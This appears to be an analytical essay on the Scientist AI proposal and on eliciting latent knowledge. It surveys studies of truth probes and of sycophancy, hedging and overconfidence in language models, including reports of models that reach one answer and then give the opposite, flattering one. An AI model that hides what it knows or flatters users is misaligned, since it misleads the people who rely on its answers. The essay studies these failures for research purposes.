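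Some parts of this reply are requirements for the developers. They must train only on marked data, use an objective whose unique minimum is the posterior, and put each asserted claim on the Explainer's list. Anyone who can read the lists can check whether the Explainer follows Requirement 4.6.

Assumptions 4.10 and 4.11 are unproved claims about what a system built in this way will learn. Assumption 4.11, which concerns meaning, is that with enough marked data and computation, the Predictor will take the intended reading of a statement into account and won't confidently reject it unless the data rule it out. Bengio and colleagues support both assumptions with informal arguments and describe them as premises to test in a real system.

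Much depends on the assumption that the network gives sentences their ordinary meaning. Requirement 4.6 ensures that "The diamond is in the room" gets a probability, but not that the network uses the sentence to mean that the diamond is in the room. The sentence could come to mean "A competent observer would conclude that the diamond is in the room", and the Predictor would then be a human simulator whose answers are phrased as facts. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the correct meaning because a claim has to fit its paraphrases, its translations, the claims it implies or contradicts, and the relevant measurements. A distorted meaning would fit some of these but would make the data as a whole harder to compress. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, when an audience member asked which part of the program might prove hard, Bengio named the possibility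 that these meanings drift, and said it could not be completely ruled out.

Christiano and colleagues had already considered whether penalizing complexity would favor honesty. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only the definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms, so the penalty might favor the translator. Their counterexample is a predictor with an enormous model of the world. If that model describes the world in terms of atoms or fields, even "How many people are in the room?" takes a long definition. As the predictor's model grows, the translator grows too, but the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator eventually becomes the shorter program.

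The Scientist AI avoids some of this by doing part of its reasoning in ordinary language. If the Predictor reaches its answer through statements such as "The thief has covered the lens", there is less to translate. But the Predictor is still a neural network, and it can also answer directly, without the Explainer. Anything it works out internally but never puts into statements would still need to be translated.

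Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge "is not fully resolved", because internal representations could contain beliefs that the Explainer never expresses as statements. They argue that their safety case doesn't need a full solution, because a dangerous Predictor would have to make many coordinated errors in its estimates of harm, and they expect such Predictors to be rare.

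In the talk, Bengio said that with enough data and computation, the system's confident answers can be trusted, and the remaining gap is that it may know things it doesn't tell. This guarantee would be useful, since a cautious user can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. In the case of the photograph in the vault, however, the human simulator gives 0.99 to a false statement. The promise about confident answers excludes this only if the Predictor interprets its statements as intended, and Assumption 4.11 is among the conditions of the paper's own accuracy argument.

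### Looking for truth inside a language model

There is no trained Scientist AI to test, so the closest evidence on these assumptions comes from attempts to find out what ordinary language models represent as true, regardless of what they output. Researchers use a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to train a probe without telling it any correct answers. They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and had the probe turn the model's internal activity into two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻. They then adjusted the probe to reduce

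[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second pushes the probe to be confident. Burns and colleagues hoped that few things in a network besides knowledge would have this structure.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a character's opinion also has this property. The researchers gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. An altered prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" after each review, chosen at random. The probes had identified the sentiment well on plain reviews, but with Alice in the prompt they identified her opinion accurately and the sentiment poorly.

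The formula allows this. A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever Alice likes a film, and the reverse whenever she doesn't, has a loss of zero, whether or not she is right. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the same holds for any yes-or-no feature of the questions. In another test, they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, and many of the probes learned to detect which word had been added.

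Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe in the Alice result may simply have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word in the proposed answer, without representing anyone's opinion. That explanation doesn't fit a further experiment, in which Alice never stated a view on the final question. The preceding examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with the method of Burns and colleagues predicted her wrong answers about companies, while two other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct ones.

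These experiments used models from 2022 or earlier and concern probes trained without labels. Probes trained on correct answers worked well throughout, so the information about the reviews was still in the network. The argument behind the experiments is less dated. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent with one another as the truth is. The Scientist AI's training also penalizes inconsistency, but consistency alone wouldn't make it honest. Its advantage is that its explanations must also fit measurements, unlike Alice's opinions.

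Later work is more encouraging about what happens when a model plays a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used probes trained on labeled true and false statements to score false claims the figure would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". A score of 0 is the average for false statements, and 1 is the average for true ones. Fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers made it take on the identity almost every time, but raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by the claims 14% of the time.

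Heavier training had more effect on what the model represented as true. A more thorough method of character training raised the figure's false beliefs by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62% of the time. The largest increase, 0.28, was for false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. It came from training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave much more broadly. So a model can usually state a belief without representing it as true, but some kinds of training change the representation as well.

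It is less certain whether a probe can detect the difference. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models, half of them given in the role of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The models produced the false statements themselves, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues had supplied them. Many of the eight existing probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when true and false answers were given under the same character's instructions.

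von Klinski and colleagues then built tests in which truth and something that usually accompanies it point in opposite directions. In one, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more likely text. In another, the instructions describe a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, the model must put its answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them. Every one of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three. Its training data included simple facts paired with answers that conflicted with an instruction, so it couldn't succeed by detecting obedience.

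A trained Predictor would need tests of the same kind. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about a claim in factual syntax and again as something people say, then repeating both questions in paraphrase and in translation. Common misconceptions would be the most informative claims to test. A Predictor that assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Most people would say this is true" and 0.02 to the claim itself isn't simulating the average person. It could still be simulating a well-informed expert, because whoever writes the test has to know the answers, and such an expert could know them too.

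## Flattery and hedging measured in the probabilities of language models

Suppose that the author of a business plan tells an AI that the plan is excellent and asks how likely it is to succeed. An author's praise is weak evidence, so the estimate should rise, but only slightly. Say that the plan has a 20% chance on the facts alone, and that the author would praise it with 90% probability if it is going to succeed and 80% if it is going to fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success after hearing the praise is

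(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22.

An AI that raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.22 gives the author's opinion the right weight, but one that raises it to 0.60 is sycophantic, even though its answer contains no compliment. The higher figure would be correct only if the author praised doomed plans just 15% of the time.

Researchers often measure these shifts in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a given piece of evidence then adds the same amount whatever the starting estimate. The author's praise should add ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12, but the jump from 0.20 to 0.60 adds 1.79, about fifteen times as much. With real users, nobody knows the percentages that correspond to the 90% and the 80%, so an experiment needs some other way to decide how much an opinion should shift the estimate.

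### The user's opinion compared with a stranger's

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures sycophancy by comparing how language models respond to a user's belief and to another person's. The models were asked for the probability of an outcome, as a percentage, under three conditions: with some evidence alone, with an added sentence saying that a named person believes the outcome will occur, and with "I" in place of the name. Any increase in the percentage for the user beyond the increase for the named person counts as sycophancy. The questions concerned how a negotiation or argument would end, whether an action in a short story was moral, and whether a behavior would be acceptable in a given country.

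All six models in the main comparison moved further for the user. The extra shift in log-odds ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Those shifts would raise a probability of 20% to 21% and 44%, respectively. When Atwell and colleagues instead sampled five answers to each question, Llama's extra shift fell to 0.35, while Claude's rose to 0.12.

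A model can score low on this measure and still give too much weight to opinions in general. GPT-4o mini shifted its probability by 0.32 when the opinion came from the stranger and by only 0.08 more when it came from the user. Treating the two almost alike is fair only if a stranger's unexplained opinion deserves that much weight.

Atwell and colleagues also checked the models against Bayes' rule. They asked each model how likely the outcome was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence was if the outcome did or didn't occur. From these answers they calculated what the model's final answer should have been. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the typical error was between 20 and 45 percentage points. When a model had already overreacted to the evidence, the user's opinion generally increased the error. When it had underreacted, the opinion usually moved the answer closer to the calculated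 value, which Atwell and colleagues describe as being right for the wrong reason. The calculation doesn't count the opinion as evidence, so this check is somewhat harsh on models that shift slightly in response to it.

Atwell and colleagues tried to reduce the flattery by retraining the small Llama on 600 of its own answers, chosen because they agreed best with Bayes' rule. The retrained model mostly stopped favoring the user, but it started deferring to the stranger as well. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, while the shift for the stranger rose from close to zero to 0.66. The user's opinion therefore still moved the answer by 0.78 in total.

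Larger models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions with a claim that a particular wrong option was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user, though the user's opinion counted for more than a neutral third party's. Telling the models that only an independent grader, and not the user, would see the answer made little difference, so the deference doesn't seem to depend on having someone to please.

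If much of what looks like flattery is a mistake in weighing claims, removing compliments from the output won't correct it. Discouraging agreement can also lead a model to reject good corrections. In a further test that included both helpful corrections and false claims, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the good advice. Instructions not to defer to users also made the models less willing to accept reliable corrections.

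### A fact and a report of it

The Scientist AI is supposed to distinguish what is true from what somebody said. Jhang (2026) measured how ordinary models treat that difference in *Hearsay or Fact?*, using everyday inferences. In Jhang's illustration, wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain seem less likely. The models gave a probability before and after receiving the new information, which began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

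Across 15 combinations of model and settings, the new information moved the probabilities in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of the 15, the hearsay wording reduced the movement, but only by 2 to 9 points. In several of the models, hearsay more often moved the probability the wrong way, so part of that reduction wasn't discounting.

The result shows that changing the wording from fact to report has a fairly small effect on a model that nobody trained to treat the two differently. It doesn't prove that the models trust hearsay too much, because people who mention a festival are usually telling the truth, and the data show only which direction the probability should move, not how far.

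### Confidence in an answer the user suggested

A model that accepts a user's wrong answer might still report low confidence in it. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, looked for this in question answering and in forecasts of how conversations would end. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points on the factual questions and by 21 to 45 points on the forecasts, where the right answer is less certain.

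Sicilia and colleagues then tested how well confidence predicted whether each answer was correct. They used a confidence rating the model wrote out and the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. On the forecasts, the Brier score fell by 7 to 10 points (lower is better) when all the suggestions were wrong. They take this as a promising sign that confidence can warn users about sycophantic answers.

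The improvement may be partly arithmetic, however. If a model is right half the time, a constant confidence of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. If wrong suggestions reduce its accuracy to 20%, a constant confidence of 20% improves the score to 0.16 without identifying any errors. A better guide is the Brier skill score, which measures the improvement over such a constant. For forecasts with a mixture of user suggestions, it stayed between about −0.6% and 1%, so the confidence figures gave almost no information about which answers were wrong.

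### Paragraphs, single words and numbers

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) detected excessive praise in 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's prose replies on moral reasoning, 54% of GPT-5.4's and 68% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. For Claude's replies on economics and chemistry, the rate was about 1% or less. Most of the excessive praise was for the user's answer rather than the user.

A model's support for a claim can also shift in prose with the user's apparent belief, even without obvious praise. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) gave 18 models about 11,000 prompts on 349 factual claims, with users who sounded anywhere from skeptical to convinced. Other language models read each reply and estimated how much a person who talked that way would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim was true. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds against the user's.

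Among the leading models, scores in conversation ranged from 1 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. At 28, a change in the user's apparent belief from 20% to 80% might move the reply from about 40% to 60%. When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a sign that states it as fact, the scores rose to 19 for Fable 5 and 70 for GLM-5.2. Botas and colleagues read prose because the probability a model gives on request may differ from the confidence its ordinary replies convey.

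Shortening the answer doesn't stop a prompt's slant from influencing it. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) allowed six models only one token per answer. When asked whether the writers of Reddit posts had behaved badly, Mistral Large 3 said they had roughly three times as often when the prompt leaned toward that verdict as when it leaned away. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio was about 1.3.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, restricted 106 models to answering "Yes" or "No" to questions about personal choices, such as naming a cat. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better name, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and rose in 105 of the models. Oddly, "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?" from 103 of the 106 models. The tentative version may be easier to accept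 because either name might be the better one, but a similar gap remained with a wording that made this reading less likely.

Tests in more than one format give no simple ranking of the formats. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, challenged models after they had answered correctly. Qwen3-4B gave up 5% of its answers in multiple choice but 36% in free text. For Llama 3.1 8B, naming an alternative answer in the challenge raised the share of replies that adopted it by 49 percentage points in multiple choice and 27 in free text. The two formats used different questions, however, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of format. When an instruction to reply with only a letter was moved from the challenge to the original question, one model caved more often and another less.

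*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes models that reason to one conclusion and then give the opposite, sycophantic answer on the final, machine-readable line. If a system showed users only that line, they would see the sycophantic answer without the better one that the model had reached first.

Numbers have a clearer advantage over prose in expressing doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Given a right answer and a wrong one picked at random, the presence or absence of hedging identifies the right one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models and found that numerical confidence scored 74% to 88% on the same measure. The two studies used different models and questions. Dai and Wang also asked for a confidence rating, while the hedges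 in the other study were spontaneous, so some of the advantage may come from asking about confidence at all, not from having the model reply with a number.

A fairer comparison would change only the answer format. The testing tool in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) comes close. It replays an identical conversation and then asks for a free reply, a yes or no, or a choice between two lettered options. Adding a request for a probability would show whether the same pressure affects a probability less than the other answers.

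### Favorite numbers and cautious forecasts

Language models use only a small part of the scale when they write down their confidence as a number. Dai and Wang asked models to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Each answer carried about 1 to 2 bits of information, out of a possible 6.7.

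Rounding alone does little harm. Under the squared-error rule, writing 95% in place of 93% adds only 0.0004 to the expected loss. Repeating the same value regardless of the evidence does more harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% confidence on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Reporting 100% instead of 79% on those questions adds about 0.044 to their average loss, over a hundred times as much as the rounding.

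Models may have copied their preference for round numbers from people, who also like them. Dai and Wang suggest that common number tokens in the training text may be responsible, and they found that models kept choosing round numbers even on unusual scales such as 0 to 73. There is less reason to think that the cluster of very high values came from people. In work that Jhang summarizes, Kamath and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight reasoning models to judge the same everyday inferences. The people used the middle of the scale, while the models leaned toward the ends.

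*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports that models, like people, can assign probabilities that add up to more than 1 to mutually exclusive possibilities. This resemblance alone doesn't show that the models are imitating people, since two imperfect reasoners could make the same mistake independently.

Models can also give too few probabilities near 0 or 1. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. For events that later happened, several models gave lower probabilities than the market and avoided very high ones, even though they had been given the market prices. This could be hedging or genuine doubt. Because the comparison covers only events that happened, every cautious forecast looks like a mistake in hindsight.

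Small changes in the request can reduce the clustering. All the models' confidence tracked their own correctness more closely on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. Jhang asked for five candidate probabilities with weights and averaged them, which reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale by 7 to 39 percentage points. In most models, though, the averages also responded less to new information.

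### Three ways to get the number

The confidence figures that a model writes out are the easiest to obtain and the ones a user would see. They have had a reputation for overconfidence for several years. Jhang cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which most confidence ratings were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Newer models give better answers, so high confidence is more often justified, but Dai and Wang's results show that these models still favor the same numbers.

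Developers can also present a claim, ask whether it is true, and read the probability that the model gives to the word "true". This avoids favorite numbers, because the model writes no digits. But a model trained to give the best answer should put nearly all its probability on "true" whenever the claim is more likely true than not, which is the problem Wagner and Abend illustrated with the biased coin.

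Models trained only to predict text don't have this incentive. In another study that Jhang summarizes, Imran and colleagues (2025) read probabilities from such models and found that larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely. That is encouraging, but a model can follow Bayes' rule and still start from poor assumptions. Yao and colleagues also found that a user's opinion shifts the token probabilities of these models too.

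A separately trained estimator learns to turn some signal from the model into a probability. The version that Sicilia and colleagues started from, called Platt scaling, has only two adjustable numbers, α and β:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = αZ + β,

where Z is the model's raw confidence and p is the estimated chance that its answer is correct. They then added terms for whether the user had made a suggestion and how confident the user sounded. On the conversation forecasts, this raised the skill score from roughly zero to between 1% and 5% when the users' stated confidence was accurate. When it wasn't, the extra terms gave no consistent improvement.

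An estimator can be well calibrated and still be sycophantic. Atwell and colleagues adjusted their models' starting probabilities to fit known outcomes, then corrected the later answers by multiplying their odds by the same factor. GPT-4o mini's extra shift for the user was 0.075 both before and after the correction. The correction could hardly have changed it, because multiplying the odds in both conditions by the same factor preserves the gap between them.

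The training target also matters. Jhang describes an estimator by Wang and colleagues (2025) that learned from probabilities people had assigned with a slider, usually two or three people per item. Such an estimator never writes a sentence and may produce smooth, sensible-looking numbers, but it learns to predict human ratings. Training a reporter on human labels has the same problem.

### What might carry over to the Scientist AI

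Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, though they say that fine-tuned language models could provide comparative evidence. Habits from approval training should therefore not carry over. The preference for tentative users that Parikh reports seems to be one of these habits. In four openly documented training pipelines, models trained only to predict text showed no detectable difference between "maybe?" and "right?", while the finished models agreed with "maybe?" 10 to 28 percentage points more often than with "right?". The favorite numbers should also disappear if the Predictor returns a value directly instead of writing it as text.

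Overweighting claims is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require a desire to please. A Predictor that receives the record "The author said that the plan was excellent" still has to learn how often authors say this about plans that fail. Written sources may not help much, since people write more about successful companies than about failed ones. Marking the praise as a communication act keeps it from entering the data as a fact about the plan, but doesn't add the missing data about failed plans.

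A probability near 0.5 could be what Bengio and colleagues intend, since they want the Predictor to be cautious where its evidence is thin. A test for hedging therefore needs cases with a known correct answer. Researchers could, for example, invent 1,000 plans, 200 of them successful, with authors who praise 90% of the successes and 80% of the failures. They could then check whether the Predictor gives a praised plan a probability of success close to 0.22.

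They could run this test on two copies of one language model, fine-tuned with the same objective, one on marked data and the other on unmarked data. If only the copy trained on marked data stayed near 0.22, that would be good evidence that the marking works. If both rose to 0.60, the result would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning might have failed to remove habits that a Predictor trained from scratch would never have learned.

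## How the choice of propositions can bring imitation back

Even a Predictor that gave an author's praise exactly the right weight could answer only the propositions it received, and users seldom phrase their questions as propositions. When someone asks "Is my plan any good?", a person or a program has to turn the question into a claim that is either true or false, and some versions of the claim will get much higher probabilities than others. The user can therefore still read what a flatterer would have written, even if the Predictor gives an honest probability for every version.

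### Turning an opinion into a proposition

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require every statement to describe a determinate property of the world. The statement that it rains in Montreal on a given day qualifies, and so does any statement built from valid ones with "and", "or" and "not". "Red is the best color" is phrased as a factual claim but doesn't qualify, because it expresses a preference. Adding context can usually repair such a sentence. The researchers rewrite this one as "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" or as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Red is the best color'".

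The two repairs can have very different probabilities. If an actor praises red in a paint commercial, he almost certainly said it, but it is quite uncertain that he prefers red. Neither statement helps a user decide what color to paint a kitchen. That user needs a different proposition, perhaps one about the resale value of houses with red kitchens.

Bengio and colleagues treat contested moral claims the same way. People disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false, but everyone can agree on whether a certain person said it. But the paper's accuracy argument covers only claims with a determinate truth value, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no guarantee of converging on moral truth.

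Rewriting an opinion as a fact about a speaker is a sensible way to store data, but it can produce misleading answers to questions. "This essay is good" is as poorly formed as "Red is the best color". A program that followed the color example might rewrite it as "Readers would tell the author that this essay is good", and a well-trained Predictor might return 0.85 because readers are kind to authors. That would be a correct forecast of what readers say, but if the system displayed 0.85 as its answer to "Is my essay good?", it would present their politeness as an assessment of the essay.

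A measurable claim avoids this. Compare "This plan is good" with "This plan returns its cost within three years". Suppose that the Predictor takes "good" to mean a return within three years with 50% probability, a return at any time with 30%, and appeal to investors with 20%. If the plan has a 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 chance of meeting these standards, the answer is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48.

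A user who needs the money back in three years might read this as roughly even odds, when the odds for that purpose are worse than two to one against.

Whoever writes the measurable claim still has decisions to make. The chance of 0.3 might fall to 0.1 if "cost" includes the owner's unpaid work. Someone who wants a high number can also choose an easier claim, such as "This plan will win at least one paying customer", which might get 0.97. If a chatbot trained on user approval writes the propositions, it may have learned to choose claims like this one. The flattery would then be in the choice of question, and no test of the Predictor's calibration would detect it. A lender could prevent this by choosing the same five questions for every plan before seeing any of them.

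### Premises and loaded words

Suppose that money is missing from a club, and that there is a 30% chance that the treasurer stole it. If she did, there is an 80% chance that she will resign by June, and if she didn't, a 10% chance. How an accusation in the query changes the answer depends on where it appears.

| Query | What the Predictor estimates | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The treasurer will resign by June | Resignation, whether or not she stole the money | 0.31 |
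| The treasurer stole the money and will resign by June | Theft and resignation together | 0.24 |
| The treasurer will resign by June, *given that* she stole the money | Resignation in the cases where she is guilty | 0.80 |

All three answers are correct. The last one is high because Q(y | x) is the probability of y assuming x is true. This lets the system answer hypothetical questions, but it also means that the Predictor takes any premise as given. A newspaper that asked how likely "the thieving treasurer" was to resign could print 0.80 under that phrase, and readers might take the figure as support for the accusation, which the query had assumed.

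As a partial defense, the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues proposes rejecting contradictory queries, as well as queries whose premise falls below a small probability threshold, especially if harm could result. But a premise with a 30% chance of being true would pass. Two simple measures would help more here. The system could show the probability of the premise next to the answer, so that readers saw 0.3 beside 0.80. Or the program could enter the accusation as a report, "A board member said that the treasurer stole the money", and leave the Predictor to estimate how reliable the board member is.

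### A context made of true but selected facts

A questioner can also mislead using only true premises. Suppose that a good product gets a favorable review 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, and both kinds are equally common. The seller enters three favorable reviews into the context. These are 0.8³/0.4³ = 8 times as likely for a good product as for a bad one, so the chance that the product is good rises from 50% to 89%.

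If we also know that the seller had twenty reviews and picked three favorable ones, the chance should stay very close to 50%, because even a bad product would get at least three favorable reviews more than 99% of the time.

In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues give the training data separate variables for which statement the data collection picked, and the update takes into account both the selection and the truth of each record. A query's context has no such variable. The Predictor conditions only on the context being true, so it will return 0.89 unless the context also describes how the seller chose the reviews. Without that description, 0.89 is the right answer to the question as asked, so someone has to know that the selection matters and include it in the context.

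This problem would remain even with ideal training. Ordinary language models have further problems, because repetition and phrasing can sway them more than the evidence warrants. Jhang summarizes two relevant studies. Schuster and colleagues (2026) found that models faced with conflicting documents favored institutions over individuals and social media, but that this preference reversed when a less credible source's claim appeared several times. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2026) found that models relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. A one-sided, repetitive context could trigger both biases.

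Small changes of phrasing also matter. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested how often three small models abandoned correct answers under pressure, using a standard script and twelve alternatives by two writers. On average, the models gave way 13 to 29 percentage points less often with the alternatives than with the standard script. For one model, the difference ranged from 22 points less often to 8 points more often, depending on the script. The samples were small, at most 37 questions per model, and the experiment measured answers rather than probabilities. Still, the results suggest that testing the Predictor with only one phrasing of each question would reveal little about its resistance to framing.

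### Statements with no sharp boundary

Rewriting a question as a measurable claim assumes that a suitable claim exists. Some critics of Bayesian reasoning, which assigns probabilities to true-or-false propositions, object that everyday statements are rarely just true or false. "The hotel is close to the station" is truer at 200 meters than at 900, and at 600 it depends on whether the speaker has luggage. "France is a hexagon" is true enough for a tourist but literally false, because the French border doesn't consist of six straight lines. These critics argue that people reason with whole models of the world, which can be more or less accurate, and that breaking a model into true-or-false sentences loses much of what makes it useful.

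Defenders of the Bayesian approach reply that a vague sentence has several possible meanings, and that a reasoner can be uncertain about the meaning as well as about the world. The probability of the sentence is then an average over its readings:

P(sentence) = Σ P(reading) × P(true | reading).

If the hotel is exactly 600 meters away and the readings of "close" that include this distance have a total probability of 70%, the answer is 0.7. The critics respond that the speaker may never have decided where "close" ends, so there may be no hidden meaning to be uncertain about. Defenders can accept this, because a variable in a model of the world can be useful for prediction even if it stays uncertain after every physical fact is known.

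The reply successfully defends the mathematics, but it weakens the case for relying on the number. If nothing could settle whether 600 meters is close, there is no outcome to compare with 0.7, so nobody can check whether the system is calibrated on such claims.

Bengio and colleagues give an answer similar to the defenders'. They require that the Predictor not confidently reject the intended reading without good grounds, so that ambiguity shows up as uncertainty. This requirement, which they call "semantic coverage", is a sensible precaution that rules out the worst case, in which the system picks a wrong reading and answers with great confidence.

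It is also a fairly weak requirement. Suppose that a Predictor gives the intended reading a weight of 5% and another reading 95%. It hasn't excluded the intended one. If the claim is 95% likely to be true on the intended reading and 10% likely on the other, the system returns

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.14,

and the user learns almost nothing about the question he meant to ask. For safety rules, the 2025 paper goes further than averaging. There, Bengio and colleagues want the system to reject an action if it is dangerous on any sufficiently plausible reading of the rule. Ordinary questions would benefit from something similar. A program could ask about each plausible reading separately and show the user 0.95 and 0.10 with the wording that produced each.

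Vagueness matters for imitation because people's use of a word determines what it means. This is harmless for "close", because users want the word to mean what people mean by it, and the Predictor's 0.7 roughly reflects how often competent speakers would call 600 meters close. "A good essay" is riskier, because people also use "good" to be kind. A Predictor that learned the word mainly from comments to authors could treat some undeserved praise as part of the word's meaning. It would then give high probabilities to "This essay is good" even in factual syntax, and no measurement could show that it had misjudged the essay.

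Requiring a word's meaning to fit its paraphrases, implications and related measurements gives some protection. If "good" essays regularly get low marks from examiners who don't know the author, a meaning based on compliments fits the data badly. But examiners' marks are human judgments too, and for many evaluative words there is little else to measure.

### Rebuilding a chatbot from true-or-false statements

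Even if the program asks only precise questions with no loaded premises, it can get a flattering paragraph from the Predictor, because statements about what somebody will write next are also precise.

In Claim 4.9 of their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the right queries can in principle recover an ordinary language model's next-word probabilities, which they offer as reassurance about capability. They argue that marking the data removes no information, since it only adds labels that separate reports from facts. For any unfinished text, one can then form a statement that is true if the text's continuation begins with a given word.

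Suppose a student shows an essay to a tutor, and the context contains the essay and the start of the tutor's reply, "Your essay is". The tutor might continue with "great", "great, though the ending drags" or "great work for a first draft". Suppose these are the only continuations that start with "great", and their probabilities are 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. The statement "The tutor's next word is 'great'" is true if any of them occurs, so its probability is their sum, 0.6. Suppose the same method gives 0.3 for "fine" and 0.1 for "weak".

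A short program can turn these numbers into text. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "great" if the number is below 0.6, "fine" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "weak" otherwise. Then it adds the chosen word to the context and gets the probabilities for the next word from the Predictor. After a few hundred rounds, it has produced a complete reply. The probability that it produces a given reply is the same as the probability the Predictor gives to the tutor writing that reply.

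Suppose the same Predictor gives a probability of 0.15 to the claim "This essay merits a top grade", as defined by the school's published marking scheme. The two answers are consistent, because tutors often write "great" about essays that don't merit a top grade, and if a system is honest, its probabilities should reflect this. But if 1,000 students submitted essays with these same probabilities, the sampling program would tell about 600 of them that their essay was great, while only about 150 of the essays would merit a top grade. At least 450 students would get praise that the Predictor's own estimates don't support. A program that always chose the most likely word would be worse, since it would praise all 1,000.

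The restriction to numbers slows this process but doesn't prevent it. Asking about each of 50,000 possible tokens separately would take a lot of computation, but the program can repeatedly halve the set of candidates. It might first ask whether the tutor's next word begins with a letter from A to M. "Great" and "fine" do, so the answer is 0.9. If the random draw selects that half, the program asks how likely the word is to begin with a letter from A to F, given that it is in the first half, and gets 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. Sixteen such questions can select one token out of 50,000, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536. A 200-token reply would take about 3,200 questions, which a program can easily ask.

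Bengio and colleagues describe Claim 4.9 as an engineering requirement and haven't tested it. The claim is plausible, though, and LawZero would find it hard to drop. A Predictor that couldn't predict flattery couldn't estimate how much a flattering chatbot would harm a lonely user, which is the kind of estimate LawZero wants from it. The model therefore retains the ability to imitate. Whether users encounter imitation depends on which questions the surrounding code sends to the model and whether that code samples text from the answers.

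### Why asking for honesty doesn't solve this

Changing the context to describe an honest tutor falls short in ordinary language models. As Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper, people told to make only true statements still make false ones, because they lie or are mistaken. A model that predicts how the text continues will reproduce this. If the context says that the tutor promised to be frank, the probability of "great" may drop, but only to the rate at which tutors who make that promise still say it.

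The Scientist AI could impose a stronger condition because it can represent whether a claim is true separately from whether someone makes it. The program could request the probability of each possible next word from the tutor, *given that the word is true of the essay*. Suppose that "great" is true of a top-grade essay, "fine" of a middling one and "weak" of a poor one, and that the essay has probabilities of 0.15, 0.65 and 0.20 of being in each group. Suppose also that the tutor's choice of word doesn't depend on the essay's quality. Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of being true gives 0.09, 0.195 and 0.02, or about 0.30, 0.64 and 0.07 after rescaling so that they sum to one.

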